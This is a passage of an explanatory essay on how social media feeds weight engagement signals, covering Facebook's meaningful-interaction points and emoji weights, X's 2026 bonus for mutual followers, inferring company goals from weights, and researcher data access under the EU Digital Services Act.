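The user's best weights don't depend on how easy each reaction is to provoke, because the two producers' efforts at manipulation cancel out as long as they leave the items' value unchanged. But producers waste less effort when more weight goes to reactions that are hard to fake, so a platform that wants to please both users and producers may have to compromise on the weights. Producers also waste little effort when predictions are very noisy, because luck then decides the order, or very precise, because a small push then rarely lets the worse item overtake the better one.

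The researchers tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. Users could react with a like or one of five emojis: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The researchers assumed that a "love" reaction indicated one unit of value, and valued each of the other reactions by its correlation with love. They estimated weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's most viewed links.

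Weights based on value-faithfulness alone favoured loves and likes. Accounting for noise as well shifted the emphasis to loves and wows, reducing the influence of likes even though they correlated well with the chosen standard of value. The noise-adjusted ranking scored higher on that standard than rankings using the first set of weights or Facebook's own. It also contained less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites, although the formula was not designed to achieve either.

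This is encouraging, but the gain in value is partly a matter of definition, since a ranking that favours love reactions should score well when love reactions are the measure of value. The results on misinformation are better evidence because they are based on fact-checkers' ratings and a separate measure of site quality. The researchers used one ranking for all users and re-ranked old links without showing anyone the new order, so they couldn't observe whether publishers would have learned to seek love reactions.

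### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

Facebook's 2018 change shows how a platform can choose one set of weights for several purposes. In January, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming videos and other media was worse for people's well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found another motive. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, with comments, likes and reshares having declined through 2017 and personal posts having declined for years.

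The new metric, meaningful social interactions or MSI, awarded points for what people did:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook used the points to measure the success of the change, and arranged the feed to encourage as many meaningful interactions as possible. A ranking designed to increase points will probably score well when success is measured in points, regardless of what people say in the comments.

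Facebook also looked at other measures. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. The change had worked by the standards of the usual procedure.

But when the company's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had become worse. A memo credited the change with showing people more trustworthy and meaningful posts from close connections, but the extra reward for comments and reshares outweighed these benefits. The surveys are weaker evidence of cause than a randomised test, since other things also changed in 2018, but they show why a rise in daily users isn't enough to tell whether people are getting a better feed.

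Emoji reactions had received their high value before MSI. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, found from the same kind of internal documents that Facebook began to count each one as five likes in 2017. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so indicated a stronger impression. It also tended to set very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt. The weight of five was thus partly a judgement about what a reaction meant and partly a way to promote the new buttons. The formula treated anger as five times as good as approval, although Facebook had not made that judgement.

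Over the next three years, Facebook cut the weights in stages. The values below are multiples of a like.

| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on toxic posts, misinformation and low-quality news. That year, staff proposed giving different emotions different weights, which one employee considered easier than building a system to recognise toxic comments. Facebook rejected a worldwide version because it was cautious about distinguishing between emotions. Researchers later found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, and Facebook cut the weights in 2020. At least part of the case for the cut was therefore about people who write posts rather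 than readers.

After the weight for anger went to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. The rarity of angry reactions helps explain why. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. Even with the original weight of 5, anger would have supplied about 2.1 billion points a week, less than 2% of the total from these three reactions. Anger could therefore greatly raise the scores of the posts that attracted it while hardly affecting the average score.

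The final cut was only from 1.5 to 0, so the result doesn't show that removing the earlier weight of 5 had no downside. Around the same time, Facebook also raised the weights on love and sad reactions and stopped counting single-character comments, which had each counted as much as 15 likes and which people used to game the system. The documents don't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

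Other proposals did appear to involve a trade-off. One part of the formula, called downstream MSI, ranked a post higher if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again, so a user's feed depended partly on other people's predicted reactions. In early tests, weakening this effect for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

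When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to her April 2020 memo, said Facebook wouldn't launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This is unusually direct evidence that MSI was more than a tool for predicting what people would value, since Facebook's chief executive was prepared to reject a safety measure to protect it. But it concerns only one decision, and in August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests of giving less emphasis to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

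Facebook's limits on harm could also fail when a post's score was extremely high. The average post scored a few hundred points, and Facebook often demoted a suspect post by halving its score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no ceiling and that a few reached a billion, so half of such a score was still enough to rank first. One reason to doubt that feeds have the thick-tailed errors of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model is that a sum of probabilities with fixed weights has a maximum. Facebook's full formula evidently had no maximum, which weakens this objection.

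Facebook gave live video a weight of up to 600 because it wanted more people to broadcast. According to an internal document, this caused several poor-quality videos to spread extremely rapidly. Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. An outsider who saw the 600 could reasonably have concluded that Facebook wanted more live video, but not that it thought a live video was worth 600 likes to the person watching.

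### X's extra weight for friends' posts

Like Facebook's change, X's change of July 2026 favours conversation between people who know each other. In his announcement, quoted in *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026), Nikita Bier called it a "small tweak" and said the company had noticed that data on mutual followers was missing from the algorithm.

X's documentation from May, copied in *x algorithm*, already listed mutual-follow graphs and mutual-follow scores among the data the system fetched. Bier may still have been right, because a system can fetch data without using it in the score.

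Moon's (2026) press article, *X's Algorithm Will Finally Prioritize Replies From People You Already Follow*, reported that users' replies would get a boost in their friends' comment sections, but in the August code the bonus applies to original posts and not to replies. Friends could still appear in the comments more often because more of them see the post. X may also have changed how it sorts replies, since *Twitter Thoughts For You* reported an improvement there too.

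In August, Bier described the change as a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts. But the code adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, which only quadruples the reply term. Bier probably described an addition of 15 as a multiplication by 15, unless the July version differed from the code that X published a month later.

Bier also told critics that X's algorithm no longer favoured replies, in a statement that 404 Media added to its report on the study by Epstein and colleagues. The weights don't support this. The change left the reply weight at ten times the like weight for strangers' posts and raised it to forty times for friends' original posts, where X expected replies to be friendly.

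He said the change reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, or about 90%. The formula shows how a higher reply weight could reduce ragebait. The invented examples below use the August weights, apply the usual 0.75 discount for the stranger, and count only likes and replies.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score without bonus | Score with 15 added | Score with 15 times the reply weight |
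|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 6% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Friend's provocative post | 1% | 4% | 0.21 | 0.81 | 3.01 |
| Stranger's provocative post | 1% | 4% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The bonus moves the holiday photo above the stranger's provocation without lowering the stranger's score. But it helps the friend's provocation most. The change reduces ragebait only if most of it comes from strangers, or if people rarely reply to their friends in anger. Whether two people follow each other is easy to check, but it is only a rough sign of a friendly reply. *Twitter Thoughts For You* suggests the more direct method of having Grok read each reply and judge whether the person is glad to have seen the post.

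A 90% fall in ragebait from strangers would still be remarkable. *Twitter Thoughts For You* found that followed accounts supplied 37% of the first 300 posts in its author's feed after the change, up from 27% in April. That is about 30 fewer posts from strangers, a drop of only 14%. For ragebait from strangers to fall by 90%, nearly all of those 30 posts would have to be ragebait, and the feed could have contained only about 33 such posts before the change.

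The bonus alone is also unlikely to be so selective. Friends' posts displace the lowest-scoring posts first, while a stranger's ragebait scores highly because the model predicts many replies to it, so it might only move down the feed. Users might then stop scrolling before they reach it and reply to fewer such posts, which would train the model to predict fewer angry replies. This feedback could eventually make the effect much larger than that of the first reordering.

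One user's feed is a small sample, and that user is unusually careful about what they engage with. Another person quoted in the same post said that 90% of their feed had suddenly become posts from people they followed. If 73% of that person's feed had previously come from strangers, posts from strangers would have fallen by 86%, close to Bier's figure. His claim may hold for people with many active friends on X but not for those with few. He didn't explain how X defined ragebait or over what period it measured the fall.

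X nevertheless kept the bonus. Mick found in early December that a reply between mutual followers still had a weight of 20. That was 28 times the weight of a like, down from 40 times, because X had raised the like weight since August.

### What a loss of time says about the aim

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* singles out the bonus for friends' posts as a change that X's repository documents from start to finish. According to an aggregator's account of X's test, original posts rose by 1.8% and total time on the platform fell by 0.13%. These second-hand figures come without margins of error, so the drop in time might not differ reliably from zero. If they are accurate, someone who normally spends 30 minutes a day on X would spend about two seconds less.

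X accepted a change that slightly reduced the time people spent on the platform. This counts against the idea that X simply maximises time, because a company with that single aim would have rejected the change. The decision also suggests that X cares about how much people post, as any platform must if it depends on its users for content.

It says little about how much X is willing to give up, however. Let a be the value to X of 1% more original posts and b the value of 1% more time. Ignoring all other effects, X gains from the change if

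1.8a − 0.13b > 0

which is true whenever b is less than about 13.8 times a. X could consider a percentage point of time 13 times as important as a percentage point of posts and still approve the change. The decision rules out only an extreme preference for time.

The change could also increase time spent on the platform in the long run. More original posts give the ranking more to choose from, and people who get replies from friends may come back more often. A short test would miss much of this, particularly because the friends who receive the extra replies may be in the comparison group. A company that cared only about total time over several years could have good reason to accept two seconds less a day now.

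Less time spent on X does not show that the platform put users' interests first. Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) warns that longer use improves X's statistics but may not reflect satisfaction. Shorter use is just as ambiguous. People may leave earlier because they have seen what their friends are doing, or because the feed has become dull. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions get shorter both when the feed is less moreish, which makes users better off, and when it stops being interesting sooner.

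In 2018, Zuckerberg presented an expected drop in time spent on Facebook as a sacrifice for users' well-being, while staff worried in internal memos about the decline in comments and personal posts. Both motives could be sincere, and both were reasons to make the same change. X's reported results are also consistent with both motives, so they can't show which one mattered more.

Changes that a company rejects can be more informative than those it adopts. If X had rejected a version because it reduced posting, even though users preferred it in surveys, that would show that X put posting ahead of survey results. Stepanov's memo provides this kind of evidence about Facebook. Outsiders could make the same comparison for X only if it published the results of its unsuccessful tests, including the weights it tried and why it dropped them.

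## What it means to say that a feed optimises something

Even complete records of X's tests wouldn't settle the fifth step, because "optimise" has several meanings, and a claim about a feed can be true in one sense and false in the others. The word can refer to the score the ranker sorts by, the error that training minimises, the measures a company uses to accept or reject changes, the company's own aims, or the outcomes the whole system reliably produces.

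### A feed that amplifies anger by accident

A feed can amplify anger even if nobody at the company wants it to and no term in the code refers to anger. For example, a formula might count only likes and replies, with X's August weights of 0.5 and 5. Suppose a typical viewer has a 5% chance of liking any post, a 3% chance of replying to an angry one and a 1% chance of replying to a calm one. Angry posts then score 0.175 and calm ones 0.075, so the feed ranks the angry posts higher. These probabilities are invented, but Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed Twitter users and found more anger in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, although Twitter's formula had no term for anger.

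In the most literal sense, a feed optimises the score it uses to sort posts. This feed's score is a weighted sum of predicted likes and replies. A calm request for advice with a 3% chance of a reply would rank as high as the angry posts, and an angry post that nobody wanted to answer would gain nothing from its anger. "The feed optimises for anger" is therefore false as a claim about the sorting rule.

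It is also false of the training. Training a predictor means minimising its loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For a yes-or-no event such as a reply, the usual loss is

loss = −ln(p) if the user replies, −ln(1 − p) if the user doesn't

where p is the predicted probability. If the true chance of a reply is 3%, the average loss is 0.135 for a prediction of 3%, 0.148 for a prediction of 1% and 0.171 for a prediction of 10%. Exaggerating the chance of a reply therefore increases the loss. More replies don't reduce it either. If the true chance were only 1%, an accurate prediction would have an average loss of 0.056, because a rarer event leaves less to be uncertain about.

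Training a model to predict replies rewards accuracy, and would work just as well on a network where anger put people off replying. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward, and a company could make replies the reward. Accurate prediction can still do harm, because where anger draws replies, a more accurate model is better at finding the posts that will start a quarrel.

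The measures for accepting changes are less clear-cut. Suppose the company tried several reply weights and kept 5 because more users came back. Some may have come back to continue their quarrels, in which case the tests favoured anger without measuring it. But the tests still selected for return visits, because the company would have kept a weight that brought people back without angering them and rejected one that only made them angry.

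By assumption, nobody at the company aims to make users angry. That could still be true after its researchers report the problem. If managers keep the weight because they would lose users by lowering it, they accept the anger as a side effect of keeping those users, as a factory owner might accept a polluted river. They still don't want angry users, but they have now chosen to allow the anger.

The statement that the feed optimises for anger is true only as a claim about outcomes, and only if the extra anger persists from month to month and across different groups of users. Even then, "optimises" may be too strong, because it suggests that the feed would restore the anger if it were removed, as a thermostat restores a room's temperature after someone opens a window. If the angry posters left this network, the ranker would fill the feed with whatever else drew replies, such as riddles. New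 posters might then discover that anger still draws replies and bring it back, so the ranker and the posters together could behave a little like a thermostat, although neither does so alone.

### How different goals lead to the same weights

The example simply states what the company wants, but outsiders have to infer it. If a company chose its weights perfectly, they would be

w* = the weights w that maximise G(w, E)

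where G is the company's goal and E is everything else that determines what the weights do, including the predictors, the users and the supply of posts. An outsider sees w* and wants to know G. This is an identification problem: the weights identify the goal only if no other goal would have led to the same ones.

The table below gives invented results for tests of three reply weights on two networks. People reply mostly to friends on the friendly network and mostly to argue on the quarrelsome one. The figures are changes relative to a weight of 2, in percentage points for the share of users who return and in standard deviations for satisfaction.

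| Reply weight | Friendly: users who return | Friendly: satisfaction | Quarrelsome: users who return | Quarrelsome: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.3 | +0.04 | +0.2 | −0.03 |
| 8 | +0.1 | +0.01 | +0.4 | −0.09 |

On the friendly network, a company chooses a weight of 5 whether it cares only about return visits, only about satisfaction, or about any mixture of the two. An outsider could not tell from the published weight which goal the company had.

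On the quarrelsome network, a company that wants return visits chooses a weight of 8, and one that wants satisfied users chooses 2. But an outsider who compares a weight of 5 on the friendly network with a weight of 8 on the quarrelsome one might conclude that the two owners have different goals, when both want return visits but have different users.

Some goals have no effect on which weights a company chooses. If a company also wants its users to be well informed, but none of the weights it tests changes how well informed they are, it will choose the same weights as a company that doesn't care about this.

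Watching one company run both networks would help show what it is optimising for. Weights of 5 and 8 fit the goal of return visits and seem to rule out satisfaction, but this assumes that the company measures both correctly. Suppose it wants satisfied users but surveys only people who have just written a reply, who may enjoy arguing more than most. The results could lead it to choose a weight of 8 on the quarrelsome network, and its weights would then match those of a company that wants only return visits.

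### What research on inferring rewards adds

Computer scientists study a similar problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which they try to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, one of the first papers on the subject, Ng and Russell (2000) characterise all the rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal. A reward of zero for everything always qualifies, because all behaviour then earns the same reward, and any set of weights is likewise consistent with a company that doesn't care what happens.

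*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) distinguishes three sources of ambiguity. One is harmless because doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, just as doubling all of X's weights doesn't change its ranking. Another disappears if we can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments, as with the company that runs both networks. The third arises when the agent may make systematic mistakes, and more observation doesn't necessarily remove it.

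To describe this third problem, the paper splits an agent into a reward R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into action, including the agent's skill and biases. If the observed behaviour is π, then

p(R) = π

An observer who knows the behaviour π perfectly still can't recover the reward R, because for any reward, some planner would turn it into that behaviour. The proof is that one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

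Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out strange ones. The table applies their argument to a company's choice of weights.

| What the company wants | How it chooses weights |
|---|---|
| More return visits | Fairly well, with some blind spots |
| Fewer return visits | By doing the reverse of what would serve its goal, with the same blind spots |
| Nothing | By picking these weights whatever its goal |
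| These exact weights | Perfectly |

All four explanations fit equally well. The last two are about as simple as an explanation can be, because they add almost nothing to a description of the weights. The first, which is the sensible one, is more complex because it has to describe the blind spots. The second is about as complex as the first, since it only reverses both the goal and the method.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That length depends on the programming language, and their conclusion fails in some contrived languages, so they present part of the argument as only semi-formal. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's reward or planning that can't come from behaviour alone.

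The same conclusion applies to platforms. Anyone who infers from a high reply weight that X wants replies is assuming that X chooses its weights competently and that a weight measures how much X wants the reaction. These assumptions may be reasonable, but they can't be inferred from the weights.

Other parts of the theory don't carry over so well. A person's reward is hidden, whereas X has published its scoring formula, so we don't need to infer what the ranker sorts by, and the ambiguity is about the company's aims. Outsiders can also learn about those aims from memos, testimony and rejected tests, while the theorem assumes an observer who sees only behaviour. Nobody who had read a company's plans for growth would seriously believe that it wants fewer return visits and is bad at reducing them.

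Outsiders don't know X's predictions or test results, whereas the observer in the theorem knows the agent's behaviour and environment completely. A company may also have no single goal to find, if its growth and safety teams want different things and the weights are a compromise.

Milli and colleagues faced a version of the same problem at Twitter, where they used the "See less often" button as an anchor. They prove that, under further assumptions, one such anchor can be enough to determine the probability that a user values a tweet. One assumption is that once a user has clicked the button, their earlier actions provide no more information about whether they value the tweet.

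An anchor for a company would be a decision whose motive we know. Anna Stepanov's memo comes close, because it reports Mark Zuckerberg's reason for limiting a safety measure. But it applies only to Facebook in 2020, and we have nothing comparable for X.

### Why weights still count as evidence

Although engagement weights don't identify a goal, they are better evidence about a company than most of its code, because staff choose them directly, while no engineer chooses a neural network's parameters one by one. X is also making a decision if it leaves its reply weight unchanged while knowing that the weight spreads quarrels.

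The weights also limit what the ranker can reward directly. Whatever the model predicts, a like can't add more than its weight to a post's score. With the August 2026 weights, even a certain like adds no more than a 10% chance of a reply, which anyone can calculate without data about users. Profile clicks had a weight of zero that month, so a predicted click couldn't raise a post's score, however likely it was. But a post that makes people curious about its author may also draw replies, which do raise its score.

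Choices of weights can also reveal how a company trades one thing for another. Suppose the company on the quarrelsome network has seen the test results above. It values a gain of 0.1 percentage points in returning users at 1, and a gain of 0.01 standard deviations in satisfaction at λ. The three reply weights are then worth

- 0 for a weight of 2,
- 2 − 3λ for a weight of 5,
- 4 − 9λ for a weight of 8.

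The company chooses 5 only if λ lies between 1/3 and 2/3. It chooses 8 if λ is lower and 2 if λ is higher. If it chooses 5, we could therefore conclude that it cares about satisfaction enough to give up some return visits, but not enough to give up all of the gain.

This is information about the company's priorities, so weights can reveal something about purposes. However, the calculation requires the test results as well as the chosen weight, and it assumes that the company believed those results and considered nothing else. On the friendly network, we could infer nothing about λ from the same choice of 5.

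In his analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan says that disclosing how a platform defines engagement is essential to transparency and doesn't require releasing the platform's code. He doesn't treat this disclosure as sufficient, because an algorithm's effects also depend on its trained models and on the feedback between the system and its users.

### Responsibility for foreseeable effects

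People are responsible for more than what they aim at. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't want to hit a child, but is still to blame if it happens. If the same applies to platforms, what X's feed optimises may not matter much. A company that can foresee that its ranking will spread anger, and could reasonably prevent it, would be responsible even if it designed the ranking to optimise something else.

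American negligence law works similarly. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The case concerned harm to a young user from allegedly addictive design. The jury's questions on negligence included foreseeability, according to the Daily Journal. Jurors awarded $3 million in damages and another $3 million as punishment. Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026) calls the verdict a bellwether for many similar cases.

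The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company liable for how it designed a platform without first deciding what the platform optimises. It wasn't a ruling on engagement weights. It also doesn't show that intentions are irrelevant, because the jury found that both companies had acted with malice.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that arise from their design, their algorithms or the way people use them. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights. Platforms must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before they deploy anything likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

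The duty covers platforms that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). These platforms must also reduce the risks they find, and a breach can cost them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In January 2026, the European Commission announced that it had extended an investigation, open since December 2023, into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

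Article 34 requires companies to look for risks, so the owners of the angry feed can't avoid responsibility by never measuring anger. They could if responsibility depended only on what a company already knew.

A company's responsibility for foreseeable harm also depends on whether it had a better option and what drawbacks that option had, because every way of ordering posts has foreseeable bad effects. Even a chronological feed favours people who post constantly. Facebook's final cut to the weight on angry reactions was an easy case, because harmful content fell and people were as active as before. If a safer ranking also hid legitimate political protest, the company's responsibility for not adopting it would be much less clear.

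Users and posters are also partly responsible, since the ranker can't spread angry posts that nobody writes or answers. But only the platform can change the ranking for everyone, and it is usually the only one that can measure what a change would do.

### Which evidence can identify what

The table ranks six kinds of evidence, from those that only describe the ranking to those that come closest to explaining it.

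| Evidence | What it can identify | What it leaves open | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with one set of weights | Which predictions affect the score directly | How much each affects the order | Anyone, for X |
| Weights over time | Which way the operator moved each weight | Whether its aims, users or predictors changed | Anyone who saves X's releases |
| Outside audits | What the feed amplifies, relative to a baseline | Which part of the system is responsible | Researchers with volunteers or automated accounts |
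| Randomised changes of feed | How one whole ranking affects people compared with another | Which weight is responsible | Platforms, and researchers who recruit users |
| A/B tests of single weights | What changing that weight does | Why the operator wants or accepts the effect | Platforms, and possibly vetted researchers |
| Launch criteria with test results | Which trade-offs the operator accepts | The motives behind the criteria | Platforms and regulators, others mainly through leaks and lawsuits |

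The order would change for some questions. Code is better than any experiment for finding out whether the formula has a term for dwell time. To check whether a high reply weight causes X to amplify argument, a test of that weight alone is better than launch criteria, because it measures the effect directly.

A record of a feed's weights over time is more informative when it gives the date and reason for each change. If X cut its reply weight the week after an audit found more quarrels, it may have been responding to the audit. But without a stated reason, it is just as possible that X had retrained its model and the new predictions needed a smaller weight.

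Audits have become harder. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X withdrew free access to its research interface in 2023 and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year. Boutopoulou also asks who will be able to check whether new safety measures work. Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits for American teenagers. The data that would help researchers test those limits would also help them test a ranking change.

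Researchers can randomise feeds without a platform's help with a browser extension, as several studies of X have done. But an extension can only reorder or remove posts that X has already sent. It can't change X's reply weight, because the predictions that the weight multiplies stay on X's servers. Researchers could predict replies with their own model, but they would be testing that model's predictions instead of X's.

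Testing a single weight avoids this problem and comes closest to showing whether the weight matters. Like other A/B tests, it may miss how posters adapt. If X found that a reply weight of zero reduced anger by 20%, it would know that the weight contributed to the anger, but outsiders still wouldn't know why X had chosen the original weight.

A company's launch criteria can answer part of that question. These internal rules for accepting a change, such as a limit on extra reports, show which measures the company uses. Records of changes that passed and failed would show whether managers followed the rules. The company's aims could still be uncertain, because it might count return visits for the advertising revenue they bring in or because it believes that satisfied people come back.

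### Access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders several ways to get evidence that platforms used to keep private. The largest platforms must explain their algorithms to regulators and pay for independent audits. Their risk assessments and audit reports are public, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe them as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir have helped build a searchable library of the reports, which makes it easier to compare what companies disclose from year to year.

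Article 40 gives researchers two routes to the data. For public data, such as posts anyone can see, they apply directly to the platform. Platforms don't always cooperate. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data for research before the Hungarian elections, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026). Public posts can help an auditor measure the supply of posts, but they don't show what appeared in each person's feed.

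To get private data, researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the act. If the coordinator approves them as vetted researchers, it asks the platform for the data on their behalf. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out the requirements in Ireland, whose coordinator is responsible for most of the largest platforms. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

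The private route could, in principle, provide the evidence that X's code lacks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw and how they engaged, data behind recommendations, and the results of A/B tests of new features. Researchers could use individual records to compare what the same person saw before and after a change in the reply weight, and A/B results might let them measure the weight's effect directly.

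A platform could object that a new reply weight isn't a new feature, although the regulation's list only gives current examples. Launch criteria aren't on the list, and a coordinator might not accept that an internal rule for approving changes counts as data. Commercial secrecy alone is a weaker objection because, under the regulation, commercial considerations shouldn't lead to automatic refusal, though they may justify stricter conditions, such as making researchers work inside a secure system.

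Researchers have been able to use the private route since October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no researcher had obtained access.

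Coordinators had still approved no applications by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. The coordinators examine applications closely and may question the researchers over several rounds. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) draw lessons for other applicants from the rejection of their own application.

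Applicants also have to work out what to ask for. The delegated regulation requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but according to Bruns's summary of the talk, the existing ones are underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers may request data that isn't in a catalogue, but someone who wants X's tests of the reply weight must first guess that X ran them. Researchers can now raise these problems formally, because on 4 December the Commission invited the public to submit evidence on how the act is working (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

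Under the rules, approval would give researchers access to data that X holds, but not control over its feed. A platform can object to a request on the grounds that the data doesn't exist. If X has never tested a reply weight of zero, a successful applicant could at best estimate the effect from records of smaller changes.
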